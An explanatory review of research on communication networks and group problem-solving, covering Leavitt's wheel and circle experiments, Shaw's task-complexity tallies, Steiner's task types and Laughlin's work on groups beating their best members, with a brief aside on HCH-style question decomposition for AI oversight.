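# Communication network structure and collective performance on simple and complex problems

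## Networks, tasks and what counts as a complex problem

A communication network is a set of workers and the ties along which they may exchange messages. The workers can be people in an office, simple searchers in a computer simulation or copies of a language model. Since about 1950, psychologists, organisation researchers and, later, computer scientists have studied how the pattern of ties affects how fast a group solves a problem and how good its solution is. The question matters to anyone who decides who reports to whom. It also matters for the oversight of AI, because one proposal for judging answers too large for one person to check is to divide a question among many workers who have almost no contact with each other.

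### One group, two wirings

Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, a doctoral thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a factory to explain the problem. Five people each run a department, and each needs the day's production figures from all five. The superintendent sends a memo telling A, B, D and E to send their figures to C, who will add C's own and return a full report to everyone. This network is a wheel with C at the hub. The superintendent could instead have put the five in a circle, where each person exchanges notes only with two neighbours.

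Both networks can complete the task with the same minimum number of messages. Bringing the figures of n people together in one place takes at least n − 1 messages, and sending the result out again takes n − 1 more, so five people need at least 2 × (5 − 1) = 8 messages in any network. If each person can write only one message per round, the wheel needs five rounds, because the outlying departments can all write to C at once but C must then write four reports in turn. Leavitt put the minimum for any group of five at three rounds, which a group reaches by exchanging partial reports in parallel, though this requires extra messages.

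This arithmetic leaves out errors and the work of getting organised. If C copies a number wrongly, the mistake goes into every report, and nobody else has the full set of figures to check it against. In the circle, several people may handle the same figure, but the five must first work out who collates what. An experimenter who assigns a network limits who may write to whom, but the group still has to organise itself within those limits. People in a circle, for example, can ignore one of their ties and work as a chain, or agree to treat one member as the collector.

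### Measuring a network

The standard measures come from graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. A worker's degree, or number of ties, is the number of others they have direct contact with. The path length between two workers is the number of ties on the shortest route between them, and a network's average path length is the mean over all pairs.

Five people make ten pairs. Freeman (1978) drew the ten shortest routes for the wheel in *Centrality in Social Networks*. Four have length one and connect the hub to each of the others, and six have length two and run through the hub. The average length is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 1.6. In the circle, five pairs are neighbours and the other five are two ties apart, so the average is (5 × 1 + 5 × 2) / 10 = 1.5. In a fully connected network, every pair is one tie apart, so the average is 1.

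In a group of five, the wheel has a slightly longer average path than the circle. Its hub makes the average path shorter than the circle's only in larger groups. With n people, the wheel's average is 2 − 2/n, which never reaches 2, while the circle's grows roughly as n/4. For fifty people, the averages are 1.96 and about 12.8. Later studies with larger groups rely heavily on average path length, but it hardly separates the wheel from the circle in a group of five. Those two networks differ much more in how far one person dominates.

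A centralised network is one in which most messages pass through one worker or a few. Freeman's simplest index of centralisation is the sum of the differences between the highest number of ties any worker has and each worker's own number, divided by the largest sum possible for n workers, (n − 1)(n − 2). For five workers the divisor is 12. In the wheel, the hub has four ties and the others have one each, so the differences add up to 4 × 3 = 12 and the index is 1. In the circle, everyone has two ties and the index is 0. The table adds two shapes that early experimenters also used, the chain (a circle with one tie removed) and the Y (a chain with a fork at one end).

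| Network of five | Total ties | Ties of each worker | Average path length | Centralisation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| Chain | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 0.17 |
| Circle | 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.0 | 0 |

Besides counting ties, Freeman proposed two other indices of centrality. Control counts how often a worker lies on the shortest routes between others, and closeness adds up a worker's distances to everyone else. All three indices rank the wheel as the most centralized network and the circle and the fully connected network as the least, but they differ on the networks in between. The chain scores 0.17 by ties and about 0.4 by control, because the worker in the middle has no more ties than the workers on either side but lies on most of the shortest routes between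 others.

The literature uses "central" and "efficient" inconsistently, and "efficient" causes more confusion. Some early writers called a network "central" when all its members were close together. By that usage the fully connected network is the most central, whereas on Freeman's indexes it is the least centralised. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) follows the current convention, under which an efficient network has a short average path length, so information can travel in few steps. This does not imply that the group performs well. Leavitt used "efficiency" for the fewest messages and the least time that a pattern allows, so older and newer papers can seem to disagree when they are measuring different things.

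### What travels along the ties

In Leavitt's factory, the ties carry pieces of information. Each person holds something that the others lack, and nobody can give the full answer until the pieces are combined, which is called pooling. The laboratory task in the thesis was a minimal version of this. Each of five people held a card with five symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that all five cards shared. Guetzkow and Simon, who used the same design in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955), regarded it as a prototype of what happens in government and business, where people assemble scattered information, make a decision and issue orders.

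Suppose now that the superintendent wants the cheapest weekly schedule for the whole plant, and all five people try to draw one up. Each has a complete schedule from the start and can work out its cost. They share their schedules and costs along the network's ties, and anyone who sees that a neighbour's schedule is cheaper can copy it. A slow network delays the answer when people pool information, but when they copy solutions, it leaves some people working on different schedules for longer, which may waste effort or lead to a better schedule.

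Peers with complete solutions can collaborate as well as copy. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) starts from the contradictory conclusions of earlier research on which network is best for complex problems. Its model treats copying and collaborating as separate acts, either of which a tie in a network diagram may represent. Peers copy when they adopt what a neighbour has already found, and they collaborate when they use their different perspectives to reach a solution they could not otherwise have reached.

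The superintendent could instead delegate by asking one person how many hours the presses can run, another what overtime would cost, and a third which orders can wait, and then combining the replies. The ties carry questions in one direction and answers in the other. No helper needs to see a complete schedule or the others' figures. The result then depends heavily on whether the superintendent divided the question well and whether answers that are each sensible alone fit together.

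Working groups engage in several kinds of exchange in a single afternoon, but experiments and simulations usually isolate one. A short path in the network helps or hurts for different reasons in each kind.

### What "complex" means

The 1950s experimenters used complexity to mean the amount of work a group has to do on its information. Finding a common symbol takes little more than comparing the cards. A problem that also requires members to calculate with the information they have gathered takes more operations, so it is more complex in this sense. Shaw's *Some effects of problem complexity upon problem solution efficiency* (1954) made this complexity an experimental variable alongside the network. Katz and Lazer, in *Building Effective Intra-Organizational Networks*, instead describe the key factor in the same research as the complexity of the information to be transmitted. This is slightly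 different, since the length of a message need not match the work it requires.

In studies of search, "complex" describes the shape of a problem's solution landscape. Each possible solution is a point in the landscape, its height is its score, and solutions that differ in a single choice are neighbors. A local optimum is a solution that no single change improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere. A smooth landscape has one peak, which anyone who keeps making improvements will reach. A rugged landscape has many local optima, and a searcher who accepts only improvements will probably stop at one of the lower ones. Simulations often use an artificial version called the NK landscape, in which the value of each of N choices depends on K others.

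In research on the division of labour, a complex problem is one with many coupled parts. Two parts are coupled when the best answer to one depends on the answer to the other, which makes it risky for different workers to settle them separately.

Ruggedness and coupling are easy to run together, and a small example shows where they part. The plant has to choose between an old and a new machine, and between a day and a night shift. Suppose that the weekly profits, in thousands, are these:

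| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 6 | 4 |
| New machine | 3 | 9 |

A plant that runs its old machine by day earns 6. Switching only the shift lowers profit to 4, and switching only the machine lowers it to 3, so the plant is at a local optimum, even though running the new machine at night would earn 9. If the new machine earned 7 by day instead of 3, the local optimum would disappear, because the plant could switch machines to earn 7 and then switch shifts to earn 9. The two choices would still be coupled, since day is the better shift for the old machine and night is better for the new one. A problem can therefore be easy to search step by step but hard to divide into separate choices. However, if the best option for each choice did not depend on the others, a searcher could improve the choices one at a time and would never get stuck below the top.

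Neither property depends much on the number of operations. Adding up ten thousand invoices is a lot of work, but there is no local optimum to get stuck on, and ten clerks can each add up a tenth of them without communicating. Results on "complex problems" from 1950s laboratory experiments, in which people did calculations with pooled figures, therefore may not hold for rugged landscapes. Results on rugged landscapes also do not settle how to divide a problem whose parts are coupled. Hemmatian and colleagues similarly warn that a claim well established for one type of task may be untested for another.

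### Exploration and exploitation

The danger of stopping on a low peak is one case of a wider trade-off between exploration and exploitation, terms the field still uses from March's (1991) *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploration is the search for new possibilities through experiment, variation and risk. Exploitation is the use and refinement of what already works. An organisation needs both, but they compete for the same money, time and attention. March argued that exploitation has the advantage because its benefits come sooner, more surely and closer to the people who do it. Practice at a method also increases the benefit of using it again, so a group can become so good at an inferior technique that it never gives a better one a fair trial. When a member of a network copies someone else, that member avoids a search, but the group loses an independent attempt.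 Hemmatian and colleagues associate diversity and independence among workers with exploration, and conformity and rapid consensus with exploitation.

### Trees of questions

Decomposition divides a question into sub-questions that separate workers answer. It is tree-shaped when each worker receives a question from one parent, answers to that parent and has no contact with siblings, the workers who received other parts from the same parent. The superintendent's wheel is a tree one level deep. If each worker asks three others, for three levels, the tree has 40 workers and 39 ties, while full connection would need 780. Two workers at the bottom of different main branches are six ties apart, and they have even less contact than that distance suggests, because what one learns reaches the other only if every worker between them chooses to pass it on.

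Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, includes an idealised version of such a tree called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how the same person would answer if they too had the machine. Each consultation is therefore like asking another copy of the person, who can consult further copies. The hope is that the answer at the top represents what that person would conclude with far more thought than one person can manage, and that an AI system trained to predict such answers could be very capable while still reflecting the person's judgement. The shape of the network matters for oversight because any loss from the lack of ties between siblings would affect the standard by which people would judge the AI. Since every worker in HCH is the same person, their errors may also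 be correlated, with all the copies going wrong on the same questions.

The two-choice plant shows how a parent in a tree can miss the best plan. In the single-peak version, the new machine by day earns 7. Suppose the parent now runs the old machine by day and asks one worker which machine is best and another which shift is best. Each worker assumes that the rest of the plant stays as it is, so they answer "new" and "day", and the parent ends up with a plan worth 7 when 9 was available. Asking in turn fixes this, because a worker who is told that the machine will be new answers "night". With the original figures, asking in turn does not help, because the worker asked about the machine is told that the plant runs by day and correctly recommends the old one. The parent then finds the better plan only by asking about both choices together.

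## Laboratory experiments on small communication nets

In 1950 Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked whether a group that could complete its task under several communication patterns might get much better results with one than with another. He had already proposed ways to measure how central a person is in a network. His students and colleagues designed an experiment to answer the question, and other laboratories repeated and varied it for about twenty years.

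### Five people at a partitioned table

Leavitt seated five people around a circular table with vertical partitions between them, so they could not see one another. Slots in the partitions let each person push written cards to the neighbours on either side, and a layered box in the middle carried cards to the other two. The experimenter made a circle, chain, Y or wheel by blocking some slots. Each booth had its own colour and a stock of matching cards, so a card's colour showed who had written it.

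In the common-symbol task, each of the five people had a card showing five of six symbols. Each card lacked a different symbol, so the answer was the one symbol that appeared on every card. Each person had six switches, one for each symbol, and a problem ended when all five had thrown a switch, right or wrong. They could write whatever they liked to each other, but they could see only which of their own slots were open. Nobody showed them the whole network or told them who should do what.

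A hundred undergraduates took part, in five groups of five for each pattern. Each group solved fifteen problems in about fifty minutes, and its members then filled in a questionnaire. The table gives averages per group, except in the last two rows, which give counts or averages for the 25 people in each pattern.

| | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct problem (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
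| Fewest messages on a correct problem | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors, all 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors, last 8 problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| People who named the most central member as leader | no central member | 12 | 17 | 23 |
| Enjoyment of own job (0 to 100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The speed result is weaker than its later fame suggests. On the fifteenth problem, chain groups that answered correctly took from 28 to 220 seconds. Leavitt concluded that the experiment had not really tested the patterns for speed, because writing and passing cards took up most of the time and a dropped card could hide any effect of the network. The difference between patterns was statistically significant on only one measure of speed, each group's fastest problem, and on that measure the chain did no better than the circle.

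One wheel group made most of the wheel's errors. The person at its hub mistook incoming reports for answers and passed them on to everyone, so the last eight problems allow a fairer comparison. The circle made the most errors but corrected 61% of them, compared with 37% in the chain and 38% in the Y. Leavitt suspected that people at the edge of a centralised network get used to waiting for an answer and accept whatever arrives, while people with two sources can compare them. The wheel groups corrected 78% of their errors, which does not support this explanation, but the confused group strongly affects that figure too.

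Members of the circle enjoyed their jobs more than members of the other nets did, but had the lowest opinion of their groups. In the wheel, enjoyment averaged 97 out of 100 for the person at the hub and about 31 for the other four. Everyone in a wheel who named a leader chose the person at the hub. About half the people in circles named a leader, and their choices covered all five positions.

Some participants noticed that they could save time by writing down only the symbol they lacked. In Leavitt's experiment, someone found this shortcut in four of the five wheel groups but in only two circle groups. These counts conflict with the statement in *Communications and Group Decision-Making* (Hiltz, 1975) that centralised networks were the least likely to find it. All five members adopted the shortcut in both of those circles but in only one of the four wheels. In another wheel, a member who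 suggested it was told not to use it. There were too few groups to show that circles adopt new methods more readily, but the results suggest that having an idea and spreading it are separate problems.

### Eight messages in any pattern

Groups in the circle sent more messages than its shape required. Any connected network of five people can reach the minimum of eight, because people can ignore enough ties to leave a tree, in which exactly one route joins each pair. A tree of five people has four ties, and any of the five can be the collector. Each of the other four waits to hear from the people further out, adds their own information and sends one message to the next person toward the collector. The answer then goes back along the same four ties, which takes four more messages.

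In a chain running from A to E with C as the collector, A sends its message to B and E sends its message to D, then B and D send theirs to C. On the way back, C sends messages to B and D, then B sends one to A and D sends one to E. A circle working as a chain can use the same sequence.

The minimum time depends on the pattern. The circle can finish in three rounds, the Y needs four, and the chain and the wheel need five. Leavitt therefore expected the circle to be fastest. But the number of rounds was a poor guide to speed, partly because a hub could write several cards in advance and pass two at once. Circle groups also never settled on a method. Most of their members said they just kept sending messages until they received the answer or could work it out. Even on their best problems, these groups averaged nearly 20 messages, well above the 14 that the three-round method needs.

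Groups could solve problems with fewer messages when they had an incentive to. Leavitt mentions unpublished experiments, run with Sidney Smith, that encouraged groups to save messages rather than time. Groups in both the circle and the chain then used the fewest messages possible.

### The problem of getting organised

If every pattern permits an eight-message solution, the network may matter mainly because some groups find it harder to agree on one. Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon tested this argument in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*. They separated a group's operating task, moving the information and finding the answer, from the job of deciding who collects, who relays and who waits. They proposed that restrictions on communication slow the group down by making that second job harder.

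One experiment compared five-person wheels, circles and fully connected networks. During a problem, members could send only coded information about the symbols, but between problems they could write anything, including plans. *The effects of changes in patterns of communication* (Cohen, 1959) reports that the wheels were fastest, the fully connected groups second and the circles last. If restrictions harmed the operating task directly, the fully connected groups should have been fastest, because they had none. The wheels also had the least difficulty forming a stable organisation, and the circles had the most. In a wheel, the person at the centre is the obvious one to collect the information, while a fully connected group has to choose among five equal candidates. Nobody stands out in a circle either, and a proposal has to pass through other people to reach everyone.

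Some circle groups and fully connected groups settled into a hierarchy of two or three levels. Hiltz reports that once they had, their average speed on their three fastest problems did not differ significantly from that of the wheel groups.

Guetzkow and William Dill followed this up with 20 five-person groups, opening every channel in the breaks between problems so that members could plan freely. They concluded from the messages that understanding the network is not enough for a group to get organised, because someone also has to propose a specific arrangement and get the others to accept it.

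Marvin Shaw, who ran many of the later experiments, objected that this evidence was only correlational, since groups with able members might both organise well and work fast. Shane (1976), in *A simulation study of one and two level hierarchical communication networks*, adds that in Schein's experiments efficiency and organisation were associated by the end, but efficiency appeared first, which is a problem for the theory that organisation produces speed.

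An experiment by Snadowsky comes closer to answering Shaw, because it gave every group a separate period to organise before the timed work began. It used four-person wheels and fully connected networks, and told some leaders to give orders (authoritarian) and others to encourage discussion (democratic). On arithmetic problems, groups with democratic leaders averaged 2.44 minutes in the wheel and 2.43 in the fully connected network. With authoritarian leaders, the averages were 3.13 and 3.20. The network had a larger effect on the time groups took to organise for these problems. Under authoritarian leaders, wheels took 6.59 minutes and fully connected groups 12.84, while under democratic leaders the gap was only about a minute.

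### When the task gets harder

Experiments with other tasks soon showed that Leavitt's ranking of the patterns did not hold for every task. Heise and Miller (1951) connected three people by intercom in five networks, some with one-way channels, and added noise to the line. In one task, each person had part of a word list and the group had to reconstruct the whole. With more noise, groups talked more, made more errors and took longer, and the differences between networks grew. A second task, rebuilding a 25-word sentence from scattered parts, gave similar results, except that an open chain now did better than the circle. The third task was to make as many words as possible from the letters of a given word. Heise and Miller found no systematic difference between networks on this task, which people could do without communicating.

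Smith, and later Christie, Luce and Macy, made messages difficult in another way. Their groups had to find the marble colour that all members shared. The first fifteen problems used plain colours, and the next fifteen used mottled marbles that two people might easily describe differently. In Smith's experiment, circle groups made many errors when the mottled marbles were introduced, but by the last five problems they made no more than they had with plain ones. Wheel groups did not improve. Christie and colleagues found that wheel groups did learn, though slowly, if the experimenter told them about their errors after each problem. The circle's advantage may therefore come from feedback, since people who exchange descriptions in both directions around a ring can discover that they have been using different names for the same marble. The person at the hub of a wheel, who collects four reports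 and sends out an answer, has less opportunity to discover this.

Leavitt had found the wheel faster than the circle, but Shaw had found the reverse with arithmetic problems. In a 1954 experiment on problem complexity, Shaw therefore gave both kinds of problem to groups in both networks. Each network had twelve groups, half working on each task. Cohen reports that the results supported the idea that the difference in tasks explained the conflicting findings.

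Hiltz gives one of the arithmetic problems. A company is moving 12 desks, 48 chairs and 12 typewriters, and a truck can take 3 desks, 25 chairs or 12 typewriters. How many trucks does it need to move everything in one trip? The desks need four trucks, the chairs two and the typewriters one, so the answer is seven. In a group of three, each person would start with two of the six facts.

The problem is "complex" only in that it requires more work on the information. Three people could work out the desks, chairs and typewriters separately and add up the results, so the problem tests something different from the experiments on centralised networks in search tasks.

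In 1964 Shaw tallied the results of eighteen experiments. Each entry below is a number of comparisons between the average for a centralised network (wheel, chain or Y) and the average for a decentralised one (circle or fully connected).

| Which network had the higher result? | Simple tasks: centralised | Simple tasks: decentralised | Complex tasks: centralised | Complex tasks: decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
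| Speed | 14 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| Messages sent | 0 | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| Errors | 0 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Satisfaction | 1 | 7 | 1 | 10 |

One comparison of errors on simple tasks and three on complex tasks showed no difference. The simple tasks were all identification puzzles with symbols, letters, numbers or colours. The complex ones included arithmetic, arranging words, constructing sentences and group discussion.

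The reversal in speed is striking, but the tally records only which average was higher, not by how much, so a gap of two seconds weighs as much as a gap of two minutes. The 36 comparisons of speed come from eighteen experiments, so many share participants and procedures and are not independent tests. The complex category also mixes calculation, where the answer is easy to check, with discussion, where it may not be. The chain is classed as centralised, though it scores only 0.17 on Freeman's index and Leavitt's chains were no faster than the circles.

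### Overloaded hubs and idle members

Shaw explained the pattern with two mechanisms, saturation and independence. Saturation is the overload of a position by the messages its occupant has to read and send and the work the task demands. Independence is a person's freedom to act without waiting for others, which affects how satisfied and motivated they are.

When a five-person wheel works on the truck problem, the hub has to receive facts from four people, work out which ones belong together, ask again for anything missing, do the arithmetic and write four answers. In Leavitt's wheels, the hub sent nearly half of all messages on puzzles that needed no calculation. In the truck problem, each extra question also interrupts a calculation, while the other four people, who could have worked out the desks or the chairs, have nothing to do. In a circle or a fully connected group, several people can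 start calculating as soon as they have the relevant facts. They send more messages in total, but no single person has to handle them all. A language model that coordinates several others could have the same difficulty as the hub.

Saturation and independence account for different results. Saturation should slow the hub only when there is enough work to overload it, which fits the reversal in speed and errors between simple and complex problems. Independence should make decentralised networks more satisfying whatever the task, and they were more satisfying in 17 of the 19 comparisons.

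Saturation is also a reason to doubt that a network affects only how a group organises. Wheels were slower in every comparison on harder tasks, even though their members still find it easy to agree on who should collect the information. Yet Snadowsky's wheels kept up with fully connected groups on arithmetic once both had had time to organise. A possible explanation is that the easiest organisation for a wheel, in which everyone sends raw facts to the middle, is a poor one for arithmetic, and that a group with time to plan can have its outer members do some of the sums first. This is a guess, because the summaries of the experiment do not describe how its wheels divided the work. Snadowsky's groups also had only four people, so the hub had only three others to deal with.

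### Practice, rewards and earlier habits

Almost all of these results come from people who were new to the task. Leavitt's groups stopped after fifteen problems, and according to Hiltz, no experimenter before Robert Burgess had gone beyond sixty. In work published in 1968 and 1969, Burgess kept four-person groups going until their speed stopped improving. Shane puts that point at 200 to 300 problems for wheels and 500 to 600 for circles. After that, groups in the two networks solved problems at similar rates.

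Burgess also gave people incentives to be quick and accurate. Fast work shortened their time in the experiment, while an error set off a loud buzzer and locked the control board for fifteen seconds. The gap between the networks was widest early on without these incentives and smaller with them. It shrank further once the groups had settled down, and disappeared with both long practice and incentives.

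Burgess's results are good evidence that the differences Leavitt found arose largely while groups were still learning, as Guetzkow and Simon would have expected. They are much weaker evidence about the reversal in Shaw's tally, because Burgess used only simple problems. Convergence after 500 nearly identical puzzles also matters little for a group that meets each of its problems once, because the time it takes to get organised is part of the time it takes to reach every answer.

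Shane built a computer model of four people in a circle or a fully connected network. When a problem went faster than the last, the simulated people became more likely to repeat whatever they had done most on it. Both networks reached similar speeds, but the fully connected one did so after fewer problems. Shane checked the model's circle against Burgess's data and wrote the learning rule into the program, so the result shows that simple reinforcement could produce the convergence, but it is not separate evidence that people learn this way.

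Groups also carry habits from one network to the next. Claude Flament had groups choose their own central person and work in a highly centralised network, then moved them into networks that were less restrictive or had someone from the edge take over the centre. Flament reported that new positions left people confused between old and new ways of working. Cohen switched some groups from wheel to circle and others from circle to wheel partway through sixty problems, and compared them with groups that stayed in the same network. *Changing Small-Group Communication Networks* (1962), which reports a series of such studies, found that groups with different histories differed in efficiency, organisation and satisfaction even when working in identical networks. A group's current network is therefore not enough to predict how it will do.

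Participants may not know the structure of their own network. In Leavitt's questionnaire, sixteen wheel members described their pattern correctly, but only one circle member did. Shane cites a similar observation by Marshall, who found from talking to participants in Cohen's experiments that many did not fully understand their network, their own part in it or how best to behave in it. Mackenzie's *Subject Performance in Two Six-Man Communication Network Experiments*, perhaps the first work of its kind with groups of six, concluded that people's behaviour made the idea of "optimal organizational behavior" questionable, even in so simple a task.

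Some reviewers lost patience with this research. Shane quotes a 1961 verdict by Glanzer and Glaser that researchers had worked the area "not only exhaustively but to exhaustion", and a 1969 review by Collins and Raven that found almost any simple generalisation was contradicted by at least one study.

Experimenters varied the task, the incentives and the amount of practice far more than the size of the group. Walker compared wheels with fully connected networks of three, four and five people on arithmetic problems. Efficiency and satisfaction fell as groups grew, but the fully connected network did better at each size. Hiltz doubted that it would still do better with fifteen or twenty people, because everyone could write to everyone else and all those messages would have to be read. She suggested that two wheels with linked hubs might then do better on complex problems. Nobody had tested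 this, probably because a table with message slots for fifteen people would have been very hard to build.

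## Experiments comparing groups with individuals by type of task

The experiments on wheels and circles compared groups with different communication networks, but they did not test whether a group of five did better than five people working separately. Other experiments, dating back to the 1930s, did test this, mostly with groups whose members could all talk to each other. In network terms, they compared a fully connected network with one that has no ties.

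### What to compare a group with

In 1932 Marjorie Shaw (not the Marvin Shaw of the later network experiments) gave three puzzles to a class of students. Twenty-one of them worked alone and the rest formed five groups of four. Groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts (53%) and individuals in 5 of 63 (8%). Shaw thought the groups did better because their members helped one another by interacting. For the next twenty years social scientists cited her results as evidence that groups solve problems better than individuals.

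Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, proposed a duller explanation. A group of four has four chances of including somebody who can solve the puzzle. Suppose that a proportion p of people can solve it alone, and that a group of n succeeds whenever at least one member can. All n members fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the group's success rate is

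1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 0.3 and n = 4, this is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 0.76. A group that solves 76% of such puzzles does far better than its average member, but its only gain from discussion is hearing the answer from whoever found it. The formula assumes that the group always accepts a correct answer and that members succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one language model.

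Lorge and Solomon applied the formula to Shaw's results:

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Predicted for groups of four | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives crossing a river | 14% | 46% | 60% |
| Missionaries and cannibals crossing a river | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of discs) | 10% | 33% | 40% |

With only five groups, the gaps on the husbands and disc problems could easily be due to chance. The formula fails on the missionaries problem, which three groups solved but no individual did.

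When a puzzle has several steps, groups can do better than the formula predicts just by combining the abilities of different members. Suppose a puzzle has two steps, 30% of people can do each, and the two abilities are independent. Only 9% of people can then solve it alone, and the one-step formula predicts that 31% of groups of four will solve it. But the probability that a group includes someone who can do the first step is 0.76, and the same is true of the second, so the group can complete both with probability 0.76², or about 0.58. Lorge and Solomon showed that a two-step model of this sort could reproduce Shaw's group results, though they had to guess how many people could do only one of the steps.

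After this, researchers no longer thought it enough to compare groups with the average person, and began comparing real groups with "nominal groups" of the same number of people working alone. Outperforming the best member of a nominal group is a much stronger test than outperforming a randomly chosen member, which a real group can do just by adopting its own best member's answer.

### Steiner's task types

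A group's potential performance depends on how the task combines its members' efforts. Ivan Steiner, an American psychologist, classified tasks on this basis in a 1966 article and a 1972 book, and researchers still use his classification. The University of Oregon's *Task performance*, a set of teaching notes, gives the group performance predicted for each type of task. Some of the examples here are standard ones, and others are simple illustrations.

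| Type of task | How contributions combine | Example | What the group could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | They add up | Tug-of-war | More than its best member |
| Compensatory | They average out | Estimating the size of a crowd | Better than most members |
| Disjunctive | One member's answer becomes the group's | A river-crossing puzzle | As much as its best member |
| Conjunctive | Every member has to succeed | Climbing a mountain roped together | As much as its worst member |
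| Discretionary | The group decides how to combine them | Playing in a band | Depends on what it decides |

Lorge and Solomon's formula gives a group's potential on a disjunctive task. On a conjunctive task, the potential is p^n, the probability that all n members succeed, which falls as the group grows. If each of four people succeeds 90% of the time, the group is almost certain to succeed when one success is enough, but succeeds only 66% of the time when it needs all four. When a question is divided into sub-questions, the task is disjunctive if four workers all attempt the same one, and conjunctive if each answers a different one and every answer has to be right.

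Steiner also proposed that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus process loss, meaning whatever it loses through poor coordination or slack effort. If 30% of people can solve a puzzle alone and 60% of groups of four solve it, the potential is 76% and the loss is 16 percentage points. The calculation depends on estimating the potential correctly. A group that pools separate steps, as in the two-step example, could appear to have a negative loss.

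### When one correct member is enough

On a disjunctive task the best member's answer helps only if the others adopt it. Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, used the word demonstrability for how far a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for it in 1986:

1. The members agree on a verbal or mathematical system for dealing with the problem.
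2. The problem gives enough information for a solution within that system. A single equation with two unknowns, for example, does not.
3. Members who are wrong know the system well enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The last two conditions depend on the people as much as on the problem. A short proof may be fully demonstrable among mathematicians but not at all to someone who has forgotten algebra.

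Laughlin's research inferred from results which rule a group was in effect following. Under "truth wins", one correct member is enough, which suits an algebra problem. Under "truth-supported wins", a correct member needs at least one other who agrees, as might happen with a vocabulary question that nobody can look up. Under majority rule, more than half have to agree, which is closer to how people settle matters of judgement, such as which of several advertisements is the most appealing. The rules make a large difference. For four people who are each right 30% of the time:

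| Rule | Correct members needed | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 of 4 | 0.76 |
| Truth-supported wins | 2 of 4 | 0.35 |
| Majority | 3 of 4 | 0.08 |

Under majority rule this group does much worse than one of its members chosen at random.

Real discussions do not follow these rules exactly. *Group deliberation* (Collins) describes a 1938 experiment by Thorndike in which people answered questions alone and then in groups. When most members already knew the correct answer, the group gave it 79% of the time. Majority rule and truth wins both predict 100%, so some groups must have talked themselves out of a right answer. *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) found, in an experiment on politically relevant facts, that communication made small groups more accurate when individuals were likely to be wrong, but less accurate when they were likely to be right.

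In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), another of Laughlin's studies, people had to work out a hidden rule from examples. Groups of four proposed correct rules about as often as the second-best of four people working alone, roughly as truth-supported wins predicts. But they matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence had already refuted. This fits the idea of demonstrability, because one counterexample shows that a rule is wrong, while showing that a rule is right can be harder because other rules may also fit the examples seen so far.

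Much of this is inference from who was right before and after a discussion. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, pointed out that few studies had observed the discussions, so it was unclear how often correct members actually demonstrated that their answers were right. Other members may sometimes just defer to someone who sounds sure.

### Letters and numbers

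*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) provides Laughlin's clearest evidence that a group can beat its best member. Ten letters stand for the ten digits in an unknown order, and solvers try to work out which letter stands for which digit in as few trials as possible. On each trial, they propose an equation in letters and receive the answer in letters, then guess what one letter stands for and learn whether the guess is right.

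A clever equation can save many trials. The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so someone who asks for the sum of all ten letters gets back the letter for 4 followed by the letter for 5. Someone who would never have thought of this equation can understand it in a few seconds, which makes the task close to ideal for "truth wins".

The experiment compared groups of two, three, four and five people with the best of an equal number of people working alone. Groups of three or more used more complex equations and needed fewer trials than the best individual. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. According to the study, three people are necessary and sufficient to beat the best individuals on problems of this kind. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found that groups of three also beat pairs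 and the best members of nominal groups on cryptarithmetic, puzzles in which letters replace the digits of a sum.

The two tasks are so alike that the results give little evidence about whether three is a special number on other tasks. They do show that a group can outperform its best member. On a puzzle with many steps, different people can supply the good idea at different moments, as in the two-step model, and the others can check each idea.

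### Assigning students to rooms

Most of these puzzles have an answer that is either right or wrong. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) used a problem with many solutions of different quality. Participants assigned students to rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and participants tried to get the highest total value without breaking constraints such as "C and F can't live in the same room". An easy version had six students, four rooms and two constraints, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. The researchers ranked the versions by how long a computer program took to find the best assignment. Complexity here means the number of parts and the dependencies between them, so it combines coupling with a rugged landscape.

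In the first phase, 1,200 people solved problems alone, which gave a measure of their skill. In the second, 196 groups of three and 234 individuals each worked on five problems, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Group members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. The study compared these groups with nominal groups of three, each represented by a random member or by the member who had earlier scored highest, worked fastest or been most efficient. Efficiency was the share of the maximum score achieved, divided by the time taken.

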